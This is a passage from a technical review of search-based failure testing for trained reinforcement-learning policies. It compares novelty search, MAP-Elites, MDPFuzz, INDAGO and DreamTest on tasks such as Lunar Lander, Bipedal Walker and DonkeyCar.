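None of these agent-testing studies shows that retraining on diverse failures repairs a policy better than retraining on similar ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger and more diverse set could make retraining more effective, but they did not test this. A direct test would be to retrain copies of one policy on equal numbers of failures, drawn from one cluster for some copies and from many for others. Every copy would then be run on failures withheld from training and on ordinary situations that the original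 policy could already handle.

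## The direct comparison on trained agents

Mazouni and colleagues ran novelty search on three trained policies and compared it with random testing, MDPFuzz and MAP-Elites. MDPFuzz, the specialised tool in the comparison, is a fuzzer that favours inputs leading to unfamiliar sequences of states. Novelty search and MAP-Elites both search for varied behaviour, but only MAP-Elites also uses reward, so comparing them gives some idea of whether a search for variety also needs a measure of performance.

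### How MAP-Elites works

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used quality-diversity methods, in 2015. According to *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024), these methods build on novelty search by also making candidates compete on fitness. Roboticists use them to collect controllers that behave differently and all work well. A tester wants situations in which one policy behaves differently and does badly, so Mazouni and colleagues had MAP-Elites minimise reward.

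1. Divide the behaviour space into a grid of 50 × 50 cells. One axis is the place of first contact with the ground, and the other is the vertical speed at that moment.
2. Run 1,000 random pushes. For each, work out which cell the landing belongs to and add up the reward.
3. If the cell is empty, store the push there. If it already holds one, keep whichever of the two earned less reward.
4. Pick a stored push, mutate it and run the result.
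5. Go back to step 3 with the new push, and continue until the budget runs out.

The push that a cell holds is called its elite. If R(x) is the total reward in the episode that starts from x, the elite of cell c is

elite(c) = argmin R(x), over all tested x with b(x) in c

Suppose a cell holds a soft landing that earned 210 points. A new push that leads to the same cell replaces it if it earns 150 points, but not if it earns 230. A push that leads to an empty cell enters the grid regardless of its score, so the grid also fills up with good landings.

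In MAP-Elites, the competition inside each cell partly makes up for a poor descriptor. If a landing that topples has the same descriptor as an upright one, novelty search treats it as a repetition, but MAP-Elites keeps it because the agent loses 100 points for crashing, and then generates new tests from it.

How strongly the search follows reward also depends on how step 4 picks an elite. The textbook version picks one at random. Lin and colleagues, who took their settings from the published code, describe a greedier rule in which the search draws a random group of cases and takes the one with the lowest reward. If the 2024 experiments also worked this way, their MAP-Elites was closer to an ordinary search for low reward than the textbook version is.

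### Three tasks and their settings

| | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test input | Two components of the initial push | 15 obstacles, each flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump | Positions of the taxi and the passenger, and the destination, on an 18 × 13 map |
| Mutation | Changes the push slightly | Changes at least one obstacle | Raises or lowers one number by 1 |
| Failure | The craft crashes or leaves the field of view | The robot's body hits the ground | The taxi hits a wall or takes an illegal action |
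| Policy | Downloaded, already trained | Downloaded, already trained | Trained for the study |

One illegal action in Taxi is trying to drop off a passenger while the cab is empty. The behaviour descriptors were the two-number summaries described earlier.

Each method ran ten times per task, with 5,000 tests and a different random seed each time. MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz used random inputs for their first 1,000 tests. Novelty search started from 100 random inputs and ran for 50 generations of 100. It used k = 3 and a fixed archive threshold, which was 0.9 for Taxi and 0.005 for the other two tasks.

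### How many failures each method found

The table gives the number of different failing inputs relative to random testing. Mazouni and colleagues report only the maximum for some of the gains.

| Method | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |
| MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | No difference | −27% |

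Novelty search was the best method on the walker, second on the lander, and clearly worse than random testing on Taxi. MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three. Its first 1,000 tests were random, so its overall gain understates the advantage of the tests that followed. If the 206% gain on the lander holds at the end of the run, the 4,000 later tests failed about 3.6 times as often as random ones.

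These gains are small compared with the tenfold improvement in the earlier example, where failures filled 2% of the inputs and 20% of the behaviour space. Either 5,000 tests are too few for the search to approach uniform sampling of behaviours, or failures on these tasks fill only a slightly larger share of the behaviour space than of the inputs. On Taxi, failures may well fill a smaller share of the behaviour space than of the inputs, because the descriptor mostly measures the lengths of the trip's two legs, and an unusually long trip can still succeed.

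Taxi's mutation may also have wasted tests, because it sometimes returns an input that the search has already run, and each failing input is counted only once. But MAP-Elites used the same mutation and still outperformed random testing, so repeated inputs can't be the whole explanation.

### How many kinds of failure

Mazouni and colleagues then counted the cells of the 50 × 50 grid that contained at least one failure. On the lander, MAP-Elites reached 189% more of these cells than random testing, and novelty search reached 138% more. The lead appeared only after about 2,000 tests. The gains in failing cells were close to the gains in failures, so both methods averaged only about 6% more failures per failing cell than random testing. Most of the additional failures were new behaviours by this measure.

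The results differ for the walker, where novelty search found 56% more failures but no method differed noticeably from random testing in the number of failing cells. The extra failures must have landed in cells where random testing would have found failures anyway, which is surprising because novelty search rewards tests only for being different.

One possible explanation is that some of the walker failures are copies of the same episode. If the robot falls at the fifth obstacle, changing the twelfth should not affect the episode, but it produces a different input, which is counted as another failure. A search that mutates a failing course will make many such copies. Novelty search should discourage them, since a copy has the same descriptor as its parent, but with k = 3 a copy of an isolated case can still score highly, as the earlier worked example showed. Counting copies would also raise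 the totals for MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz, which likewise found more failures on the walker without covering more failing cells. Nobody has checked this explanation, though doing so would only require counting how many failing episodes are identical.

The cell size may also matter. If a descriptor ranges over one unit, a grid cell is 0.02 wide, four times the archive threshold. Novelty search can then reward differences within a single cell, which the grid does not record.

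Covering more behaviour overall did not guarantee covering more failing behaviour either. On the lander, novelty search reached up to 20% more cells in total than random testing, and MAP-Elites 14% more, but MAP-Elites reached more failing cells. Novelty search used some of its tests to explore soft landings, while MAP-Elites ran more of its tests near crashes.

### The spread of final states

The lander results look worse on the other measure of diversity, the average distance from each final state to its three nearest neighbours. The failures found by novelty search and MAP-Elites were up to 30% closer together than those found by random testing. Mazouni and colleagues attribute this to the slides, described earlier, into the same edge of the terrain.

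A simpler explanation is that points in a fixed area get closer together when there are more of them. In two dimensions, the typical distance to a near neighbour is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points. Two dimensions is a reasonable assumption here because a lander push has two numbers and each push leads to one final state. With 206% more failures scattered over the same area, the distance would fall by about 43%, and with 152% more it would fall by about 37%. A fall of 30% is smaller than either, so it is not evidence that the two methods found less varied crashes, and it could even mean that their crashes covered a wider area. A fair comparison would draw the same number of failures from each method before measuring the distances.

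MDPFuzz found about as many lander failures as random testing, so its figure doesn't have this problem. Its failure states were around 10% further apart than those found by random testing, but its failing landings covered no more cells.

On Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but they were up to 50% further apart than those of random testing. The lower count explains only part of this difference, because having 27% fewer points would increase the distance by about 17% in two dimensions and by less in higher dimensions. The final states of all MDPFuzz's episodes, including passes, were also 40% further apart. By the last generations, novelty search's failure states were about as far apart as MDPFuzz's, though its results varied a lot between runs. Taxi was the one task where novelty search found fewer failures than random testing, but the failures it found may have been more varied.

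### Changing the descriptor

Mazouni and colleagues repeated the walker experiment with three other pairs of numbers. They chose these from summaries that earlier researchers had designed for the same robot, such as joint force, hip angle and speed, and how often both feet leave the ground.

Novelty search's results depended heavily on which pair was used as the descriptor. With the best pair, it found about 90% more failures than random testing, and with the worst about 20% fewer. The policy, obstacles, mutation and budget were the same, so the difference came from the descriptor alone. MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with every pair, from 11.5% more at worst to 30% more at best.

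The difference makes sense if reward guides most of the MAP-Elites search. When the descriptor doesn't separate falls from ordinary walking, novelty search doesn't favour falls, but MAP-Elites can still keep them because of their low reward.

The number of failing cells hardly changed from one pair to another. Even when novelty search nearly doubled the number of failures, it did not find notably more failing behaviours. A descriptor that works well for finding failures therefore does not necessarily help find different kinds of failure.

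In their summary, Mazouni and colleagues describe the other descriptors as "all competitive". That is a fair description of the MAP-Elites results, but it overstates how well novelty search did. A tester has to choose a descriptor before knowing how it will perform, and all of these were sensible summaries from people who had studied the walker. The experiment also makes the results on the other two tasks less certain, because novelty search ran with only one descriptor on each. With a different one, it might have won on Taxi or lost on the lander.

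### What the archive thresholds excluded

Whether the threshold of 0.005 kept any tests out of the archive depends on how the landings were spread. If it kept none out, the archive would be a log of all the tests. If the archive held 5,000 landings scattered at random over a square with sides of 1, a new landing would be about 0.010 from its three nearest neighbours on average, twice the threshold. Only about 4% of new cases would score too low to be added at that point, and about 1% over the whole run.

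But a competent policy doesn't scatter its landings like that. Suppose half of them fell in a small patch with sides of 0.1, close to the pad and at low speed. Once the patch held roughly 200 entries, most new landings there would score below the threshold and be left out. The threshold would then thin out ordinary landings and admit nearly all unusual ones, which is what a tester would want.

Mazouni and colleagues do not report archive sizes. They have published scripts for rerunning all three tasks, so a reader could find the sizes by counting the archive entries at the end of each run.

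The effect of the Taxi threshold, 0.9, is easier to work out, and it is mainly to filter out duplicates. Taxi's descriptor consists of whole numbers, so two different descriptors are always at least 1 apart. The first trip with a given pair of counts so scores at least 1 and always enters the archive. A repeat enters only if its other nearest neighbours are far enough away. With one earlier copy and two neighbours at distance 1, it scores 0.67 and stays out. If those two neighbours are both diagonal, at distance 1.41, it scores 0.94 and gets in.

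That also limits how much novelty could help on this task. Once the search has covered most of the possible combinations of trip lengths, it has hardly any new behaviour left to find, however many failures remain.

### Ten runs, one policy, no randomness

Mazouni and colleagues report medians and quartiles over ten runs per method but no significance tests, so the differences they call "significant" are judgements from the plots. With so few runs, a standard test reliably detects only large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

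For the walker, at least the random-testing baseline should be steady. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, reports a measured failure rate of 1.6% for a walker policy from the same public collection. At that rate, 5,000 random tests find about 80 failures, and chance moves the total by about nine either way. A gain of 56% is well outside that range, but it is a poor guide to what a single run will find if the guided search's results vary a lot.

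Novelty search's results varied a lot between runs on the lander. Mazouni and colleagues attribute this to its initial population, which seems likely, because it started with 100 random inputs while MAP-Elites started with 1,000. They did not test this explanation by giving novelty search a larger initial population. If the initial population is the cause, enlarging it would fix the problem using only a fraction of the budget. A tester who can do several runs may not mind the variation, because searches that go different ways may find different failures.

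The ten seeds varied the search, but each task had only one trained policy. The runs therefore can't show whether the ranking would hold for another lander policy, or for the same one after more training. The evidence across different kinds of policy is limited to three cases.

All the tests were also deterministic, and Mazouni and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the search to failures that appear under one particular random seed. If random wind affected the landing, the same push might cause a crash in three episodes out of ten, so the test would have no single descriptor to record.

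AIhub's *Benchmarking quality diversity algorithms on neuroevolution for reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that noise makes it harder for these algorithms to measure both performance and novelty. Novelty search would breed from pushes that landed oddly once by chance, and most of their offspring would land normally. MAP-Elites would store a push that crashed once by chance and might keep it for the rest of the run. Running every push five times would help with both problems, but a budget of 5,000 episodes would then cover only 1,000 pushes.

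Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues address this problem in a journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*. They run each test several times and use the variation between executions to define a behaviour space that needs no knowledge of the task. They again compare two quality-diversity algorithms with a specialised testing tool on three environments, and find that this general-purpose descriptor can work. Using it would remove the need to choose a behaviour space for each task, a choice that strongly affected novelty search's results on the walker.

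Their 2024 study concluded that quality-diversity search improves both the detection and the diversity of faults. The later journal article is more cautious about the number of faults, concluding that the search improves diversity "without significantly reducing fault discovery". A tester who mainly wants to find many faults therefore has reason to expect less than the lander figures suggested.

### Whether reward deserves the credit

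Mazouni and colleagues conclude that novelty search can be outstanding but is too unstable to recommend, and that testers should use a method that also considers quality. This is sound practical advice for these three tasks. Novelty search did worse than random testing on Taxi, and on the walker with a poor descriptor, while MAP-Elites never did, whatever the descriptor.

It is less secure as an explanation, because the comparison includes no search driven by reward alone. Random testing uses neither novelty nor reward, novelty search uses only novelty, and MAP-Elites uses both. On the lander, the advantage of MAP-Elites might come entirely from reward, in which case a plain genetic search for low reward would have found just as many crashes without a grid. MAP-Elites might equally need the grid to avoid getting stuck. The greedy selection that Lin and colleagues describe makes the first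 possibility harder to dismiss.

The gap between MAP-Elites and novelty search does not measure the value of adding reward, because the two also differ in how many random tests they start with, how they judge similarity, and whether they breed new tests from everything stored or from the latest population. A cleaner experiment would add a reward term to novelty search and change nothing else, or run MAP-Elites with a random number in place of the reward.

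The study does not compare novelty with a pure objective. It does show that novelty alone can beat random testing by a wide margin, but can also do worse.

### Later reruns

Two groups reran the quality-diversity method in 2026. Lin and colleagues used the MAP-Elites version, which needed no fewer tests than random testing to find a first failure on the lander, as the counts given earlier show. This doesn't contradict the large lander gains of 2024, because those counts stop at the first failure and the 2024 lead in failing behaviours took about 2,000 tests to appear.

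Lin and colleagues also estimated how widely 10,000 tests from each method spread over the inputs, using an entropy based on nearest-neighbour distances. When this entropy is converted into volume, the MAP-Elites tests filled about 30% as much of the input space as random tests did on the lander and on Mountain Car, and about 1% as much on Cart Pole. The search had concentrated around failures it had already found, which explains how it could miss a whole region of others. Tests with a low spread over inputs may still produce varied behaviour, but such a lopsided sample is a poor basis for judging where a policy is safe.

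Kang and colleagues gave each method 12 hours instead of a fixed number of tests and repeated every experiment five times. They do not specify whether the method they call QDFuzz ran MAP-Elites or novelty search. They counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy passed the same situation, which should exclude most impossible situations. The table gives their averages for the walker, and its last column counts clusters of crash trajectories.

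| Method | Tests in 12 hours | Crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | Clusters reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 13.0 |

QDFuzz found three times as many crashes per test as random testing, a much bigger lead than any method had on the walker in 2024. But each of its tests took more than three times as long, so random testing found more crashes in the same 12 hours. A random walker test took only about a tenth of a second, so any extra computation substantially reduced the number of tests that could be run. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator where a test took around 20 seconds, QDFuzz ran nearly as many tests as random testing. It averaged 195 crashes to random testing's 157, but its standard deviation was about 130, so five runs aren't enough to show that it was better.

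On the walker, QDFuzz had a much higher crash rate than random testing but reached hardly any more clusters. The 2024 study found the same using grid cells instead of clusters. Two groups with different measures thus agree that, on this robot, quality-diversity search produces more failures per test but hardly any more kinds of failure.

MDPFuzz did much better here than in the 2024 comparison. Kang and colleagues ran an updated version because *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) had reported bugs and mismatched settings in the original and advised against using MDPFuzz's model of which states the search has covered. The 2024 comparison used that model, so it probably understated how well MDPFuzz can perform.

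Kang and colleagues also trained the walker further on the crashes from each method and then searched for crashes again. After training on QDFuzz's crashes, a new QDFuzz search found 41.5% fewer crashes, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz found 31% more. The policy had improved on the failures that QDFuzz tends to find and had become worse on many others. If QDFuzz's crashes had covered the policy's weaknesses broadly, the other searches should also have found fewer crashes.

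## Experiments with failure predictors, with and without a diversity term

Mazouni and colleagues did not run a search that aimed only at failure, so they could not show how novelty search compares with a good search of that kind. The strongest such searches use a failure predictor, a model that estimates from the test input alone how likely the policy is to fail. A prediction can take as little as a millisecond, so a search can score thousands of inputs and run the policy only on the few most likely to make it fail.

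In an early example, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a failure predictor on the agent's training history and used it to choose which inputs to run. STARLA, the genetic search by Zolfagharian and colleagues, combines a predicted failure probability with the reward.

### How INDAGO works

Biagiola and Tonella built INDAGO, a search tool that uses such a predictor. They tested it on an agent that parks a car, one that keeps a humanoid robot on its feet, and one that drives around a track in the DonkeyCar simulator. A test input for the parking agent specifies the target space, the car's starting position and heading, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied.

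While an agent trains, it plays thousands of episodes with different inputs and fails in some of them. INDAGO takes the input and the pass/fail verdict of each episode from the training log. It drops the earliest episodes because the agent fails almost everywhere at that stage, so they reveal little about the finished policy. The best predictor for Parking used only the second half of the log.

A small neural network then learns to predict the verdict from the input. Failures are rare, and a network could do well by always predicting a pass, so each episode of class c gets the weight

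w_c = N / (2 · n_c)

where N is the number of episodes and n_c the number in that class. If 50 of 1,000 episodes failed, each failure counts 10 times and each pass about half a time.

INDAGO can search for inputs with a high predicted failure probability in two ways. The hill climber takes one recorded failure, makes several altered copies, moves to the copy with the highest prediction, and repeats until time runs out. The genetic search does the same with a population of recorded failures and also combines pairs of them. Both can use the network's gradient to choose what to alter. For example, if turning the car further left would raise the prediction most, the mutation turns it left.

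Recorded failures are useful starting points even if the finished policy can handle them, because it may barely succeed. A car that once failed to reach a space ahead of it may now park there, but fail again if it starts facing the other way.

Each search returns the input with the highest prediction, and the tester runs the policy from that input in the simulator to check whether the policy fails. A search can make progress even with an inaccurate predictor, if the predictions tend to rise as inputs get closer to causing a failure. On Parking, only 24% of the episodes that the predictor classified as failures had failed, and it detected only 17% of the failures.

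### What INDAGO found in 2023

Biagiola and Tonella generated 100 tests per run and repeated each run ten times. The table gives the average number of failures. The two INDAGO rows show the versions that started from recorded failures and used the gradient. "Sampling" is the method of Uesato and colleagues, which draws many random inputs and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

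| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying recorded failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

On Parking and DonkeyCar, the genetic search found dozens of times as many failures as random testing. No method in the lander and walker experiments outperformed random testing by nearly as much, but those experiments used different tasks and budgets 50 times as large.

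Biagiola and Tonella prefer the hill climber because its failures were more varied. This might matter to a tester because different tracks can expose the same failure. In the genetic search on DonkeyCar, the failing tracks were spread almost evenly over the clusters of inputs, with an entropy of 98%, but the car left most of them in a similar way, and the entropy of its trajectories was only 13%.

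The last row of the table counts against INDAGO. On Parking, rerunning old failures, which requires no predictor, produced more failures than either search. Replaying can't discover new failures, though, and Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both replay and search because the two sets of failures complement each other. They support this with a purity score, which is p² + (1 − p)² for a cluster where a share p of the failures comes from one method. They note that the average was always above 50%, but with two methods this score can never be lower than 50%. The hill climber's average was 68%, which corresponds to an 80–20 split, so the two sets overlapped a good deal.

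They also tested INDAGO without useful recorded failures. They trained the agents in easier environments, started the hill climber from random inputs, and compared the classifier with a model that predicts a graded measure of danger.

| Task | Graded measure | Failures with the classifier | Failures with the graded measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Length of the episode | 3 | 3 |
| Humanoid | How close the robot came to falling | 3 | 12 |
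| DonkeyCar | Greatest distance from the centre of the track | 3 | 10 |

The measures for Humanoid and DonkeyCar get worse as the agent approaches failure, but a long parking episode may only mean that the car started far from its space. As with reward, the objective helped where it reflected how close the agent was to failure, but here someone who understood the task had to design it.

### Outdated labels

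The verdicts in a training log come from runs of earlier versions of the agent, so Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged inputs with the finished agents to see how many verdicts still held.

| Task | Inputs rerun | Failed in the log, now passed | Passed in the log, now failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

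Only 2% to 10% of the verdicts changed, but failures are rare, so the changes affected a large share of the failures. Judging by the failure rates in the logs, about 60% of the recorded failures on Parking and Humanoid and nearly 40% of those on DonkeyCar no longer occurred.

Learning doesn't explain all of this. Agents take some random actions during training to explore, and one of these may cause a failure. The Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators are also not deterministic, and Xu and colleagues reran each input only once. On Humanoid, almost as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, which looks more like chance than improvement in the agent.

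A predictor trained on such a log partly learns where an earlier version of the agent failed. INDAGO's results show that it can still be useful, but its highest predictions may point to weaknesses that training has since removed.

### Adding diversity as a second objective

Biagiola and Tonella ended by proposing to build diversity into the search, and Bartlett and colleagues did so in 2025 with INDAGO-Nexus. It keeps INDAGO's classifier and gives every candidate input x two scores:

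O₁(x) = predicted failure probability of x

O₂(x) = (1/|A|) Σ dist(x, a), summed over every a in A

A is the archive of tests selected so far. The search evolves a population of 50 inputs for up to 50 generations, favouring those that no other input beats on both scores. It then adds one of these inputs to the archive and starts again. The tester runs the archived tests at the end.

The second score resembles the novelty score, but it compares inputs instead of behaviours and averages over the whole archive instead of the k nearest cases. Suppose the archive holds four inputs, one at each corner of a square with sides of 1.

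| Candidate | Average over all four | Average over the nearest three | Distance to the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty centre | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| A copy of one corner | 0.854 | 0.667 | 0 |

Averaging the distance to every archived test ranks the copy above the empty centre, because the copy is far from the other three corners. The average distance to a fixed set of points is a convex function, so within a box it is always greatest at a corner. The score therefore pushes the search towards extreme inputs and does little to fill gaps in the middle. It is also not very sensitive to repetition, because each test in an archive of 50 contributes only 2% of the average, whereas one close neighbour can greatly reduce a score with k = 3.

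This probably matters less on Parking than in the example, because 20 of the 24 numbers in a parking input record whether a space is occupied. Those numbers can only be 0 or 1, so there are few intermediate values to miss. Bartlett and colleagues also tried a second diversity score, the distance to the nearest cluster of inputs, and both versions reached a median of seven kinds of failure on Parking. Neither version used the k nearest neighbours.

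### What the diversity term gained

Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO and INDAGO-Nexus 50 times on each task and counted each cluster of failing trajectories as one unique failure. With the average-distance score, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 unique failures on Parking, compared with INDAGO's 5, and 5.5 on DonkeyCar, compared with 3. Both found a median of 1 on Humanoid. On Parking, however, the total number of failures fell from 14.5 with INDAGO to 10 with INDAGO-Nexus.

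The baseline was INDAGO's genetic search, chosen because it had found the most failures. INDAGO's hill climber had found more varied failures, so the gain over that version may be smaller.

At the end of each search, INDAGO-Nexus can select either the input that best balances the two scores or the one with the highest predicted failure probability. Comparing these two options isolates part of the effect. The table gives medians for the version that used the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II and the cluster-based diversity score.

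| Selected input | Parking: all failures | Parking: unique failures | DonkeyCar: all failures | DonkeyCar: unique failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best balance | 10 | 7 | 30 | 5 |
| Highest prediction | 7 | 4 | 34 | 6 |

On Parking, selecting inputs for diversity as well as predicted failure probability produced more kinds of failure and more failures overall. The higher total is surprising, because this method accepts inputs with a lower predicted probability of failure. Perhaps the inputs with the highest predictions were similar, so that one prediction error led to many tests that found no failure.

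On DonkeyCar, selecting for diversity didn't help. With either selection rule, the method still found more unique failures than INDAGO's three, so the improvement there must come from some other part of the method. That could be the diversity score's influence during the search or the different evolutionary algorithm.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than INDAGO. But INDAGO's times hardly varied. The median was 150.53 on Parking and 150.50 on Humanoid, a much harder task, and the middle half of the 50 runs differed by only a few hundredths. A fixed time limit would produce that pattern. INDAGO searches until its time runs out, while INDAGO-Nexus stops when it no longer makes progress, so the comparison probably reflects the stopping rules more than the difficulty of finding a failure.

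Later work focused on the predictor. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, Montero González (2025) used a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. In May 2026, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella posted a version of INDAGO-Nexus that compares five types of predictor on the same three tasks. According to Xu and colleagues, the comparison showed that the best type depends on the task.

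### Predicting failure by imagining the episode

INDAGO's classifier maps the input directly to a verdict and ignores the steps in between, although the training log usually records them. DreamTest, the predictor that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, learns from those steps. It is a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next in an environment.

Given a new input, DreamTest sets up an internal state that represents the start of the episode. It then predicts the policy's first action, updates the state, predicts the next action, and so on. At every step it also estimates the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. The failure score is

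s(x) = average over K imagined episodes of Σₜ P(ends at step t) · P(failure if it ends at t)

If an imagined drive has a 50% chance of ending at step 100 with a failure probability of 0.2, and otherwise ends at step 200 with a failure probability of 0.8, its score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Averaging over several imagined episodes allows for different ways the same start could develop.

To measure how well the scores predict failures, Xu and colleagues ranked inputs by score and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. On Parking, with pass/fail labels from the finished agent, the failure rate was 0.014. INDAGO's classifier scored 0.061 and DreamTest scored 0.120. On DonkeyCar, the classifier scored 0.235 and DreamTest scored 0.422.

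Removing the imagined episode but keeping what the network had learned from the individual steps cut the score by more than half on DonkeyCar and made almost no difference on Humanoid. A Humanoid input already describes the robot's pose and joint speeds, which largely determine whether it will fall. In DonkeyCar, whether the car stays on the track depends on how it takes each bend.

### New failures in 50 simulator runs

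Each predictor then guided three kinds of search. INDAGO's hill climber and genetic search both started from recorded failures. The third, ranking, scored 3,000 new random inputs and selected the highest, much as Uesato and colleagues had done. Every method proposed 50 inputs, and Xu and colleagues counted only failures absent from the training log.

The best DreamTest versions found 14.5 new failures on Parking, 21.5 on Humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar, averaged over ten runs. The best rival predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The Humanoid difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). These top versions all average the predictions of ten separately trained models, so the results depend on which versions are compared. The table shows results for Parking.

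| Method | New failures in 50 tests |
|---|---|
| DreamTest, ten models, hill climbing | 14.5 |
| INDAGO's classifier, ten models, genetic search | 11.2 |
| DreamTest, one model, hill climbing | 10.2 |
| INDAGO-Nexus | 5.7 |
| INDAGO's classifier, one model, genetic search | 5.4 |
| INDAGO's classifier, one model, hill climbing | 4.8 |
| INDAGO's classifier, one model, ranking | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 0.5 |

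INDAGO-Nexus uses a single classifier, so the fair comparison is with the single-classifier searches. Its lead of 0.3 new failures over the genetic search is far too small to distinguish from chance, since both results had a standard deviation of about 2. On this task, adding diversity did not noticeably change the number of new failures, while averaging ten classifiers doubled it.

That seems at odds with the earlier result, in which INDAGO-Nexus found about a third fewer failures than INDAGO on Parking. But the earlier count included repetitions of recorded failures. If many of INDAGO's extra failures were repetitions, the diversity term reduced the number of distinct failures by less than it seemed to. The two studies used different set-ups, so this is a guess.

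When Xu and colleagues reran the DonkeyCar log, 12.8% of its tracks caused a failure. At that rate, 50 random tests should find about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one. The randomly generated tracks were probably easier than the logged ones, so starting from the log is itself an advantage over the random baseline.

Counting simulator runs also leaves out the time needed to train and use the predictor. Training ten DreamTest models for Parking one after another takes over three hours, and the hill climber takes up to another hour. Random testing would need around 1,450 tests to find as many failures, which would take about four hours at ten seconds each. The predictor would take roughly as long as random testing the first time, but it would save hours after that because the tester can reuse it for the same agent. With a slower simulator, it would save time from the first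 use.

### An objective that traps the search

The weakest DreamTest result came from the genetic search on DonkeyCar. Of its 36.8 failures per run, 33.0 were exact copies of tracks in the training log. The 3.8 new failures covered only 1.1 clusters of behaviour. Ranking fresh tracks with the same predictor found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters.

The search begins with tracks on which the car has already failed, and the predictor correctly gives them high scores. A mutated track replaces its parent only if it scores higher, which is difficult when the parent's score is already close to the maximum. Many mutations also produce an invalid track, such as one that crosses itself, and INDAGO then keeps the original. The search therefore returns one of the tracks it started with.

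This differs from the deception in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. Here the predictor correctly identifies tracks that cause failures, so the search has already achieved its objective before it begins. The score does not reward finding a different failure.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accuracy made the trap worse, because less accurate predictors give noisier scores that let the search move away. Their figures only partly support this. On DonkeyCar, the genetic search found more new failures with two of the other five ten-model predictors than with DreamTest, but fewer with the remaining three. Five of the six predictors did better with ranking than with the genetic search, so the recorded starting points seem to matter more than the predictor's accuracy.

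The same problem casts doubt on some of INDAGO's 2023 results. The next table compares the genetic search with sampling or ranking. Both studies used a single INDAGO classifier.

| Task | All failures in 100 tests, Biagiola and Tonella: sampling | Genetic search | New failures in 50 tests, Xu and colleagues: ranking | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 13 | 27 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| DonkeyCar | 5 | 42 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

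On Parking, the genetic search still leads when only new failures count. On DonkeyCar, it goes from leading eight to one to trailing one to ten. The two studies used different training logs, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but many of the 42 failures were probably old ones.

A novelty score would discourage this repetition if the archive already contained the logged failures, because an exact copy would have a neighbour at distance zero. It takes less work, though, to reject any input that is already in the log, or to use ranking, which never starts from the log. Rejecting exact copies still leaves near-copies that fail in the same way. A diversity term might help with those, but Xu and colleagues could run INDAGO-Nexus only on Parking, because its published code supports no other task.

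### Novelty search without an objective

None of these studies ran pure novelty search. They compare methods that search for failures. INDAGO-Nexus adds diversity to such a search but always uses the predicted failure probability as well. It therefore remains unknown whether novelty search would find more failures, or more kinds of failure, than INDAGO or DreamTest on these tasks.

Novelty search could hardly compete with only 50 tests, because the version that Mazouni and colleagues used starts with 100 random inputs and would just be random testing under this budget. A larger budget would let the search use the results of earlier episodes. Novelty search also needs no training log, which is a practical advantage because a tester who has downloaded a finished policy usually doesn't have one.

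A learned model could also supply the behaviour that novelty search needs. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Tjanaka and colleagues, 2022) combines a learned model with quality-diversity search to generate varied environments with fewer simulations. DreamTest already generates whole imagined episodes, so a search could calculate behaviour descriptors from those and run only the inputs whose imagined behaviour is new. Xu and colleagues name novelty-aware search as future work.

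The imagined episodes may not yet be accurate enough for calculating novelty scores. After 30 steps on Parking, DreamTest's predictions were off by 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.91 for always predicting the average training episode. On DonkeyCar the figures were 0.55 and 0.60, so the imagined drive was hardly more accurate than the average one. Such predictions can still help rank tracks by danger, but novelty scores calculated from them might be high mostly because of the model's errors.

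## Fuzzing experiments with other novelty signals

Fuzzers that test trained policies use novelty as one of several criteria for keeping a test input. A researcher can turn off the novelty criterion and leave the rest of the fuzzer unchanged, which isolates the effect of novelty better than comparing two different methods.

### How a policy fuzzer works

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes a fuzzer that later tools have adapted. The fuzzer keeps a pool of starting situations and repeats a simple cycle.

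1. Fill the pool with random test inputs.
2. Pick one input from the pool, favouring those with high energy.
3. Mutate it slightly and run an episode from the result.
4. If the policy fails, record the failure.
5. If the policy passes, add the new input to the pool if its episode was novel or earned less reward than its parent's. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Go back to step 2.

The energy of an input x measures how strongly a small change Δ affects the total reward R:

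energy(x) = |R(x) − R(x + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖

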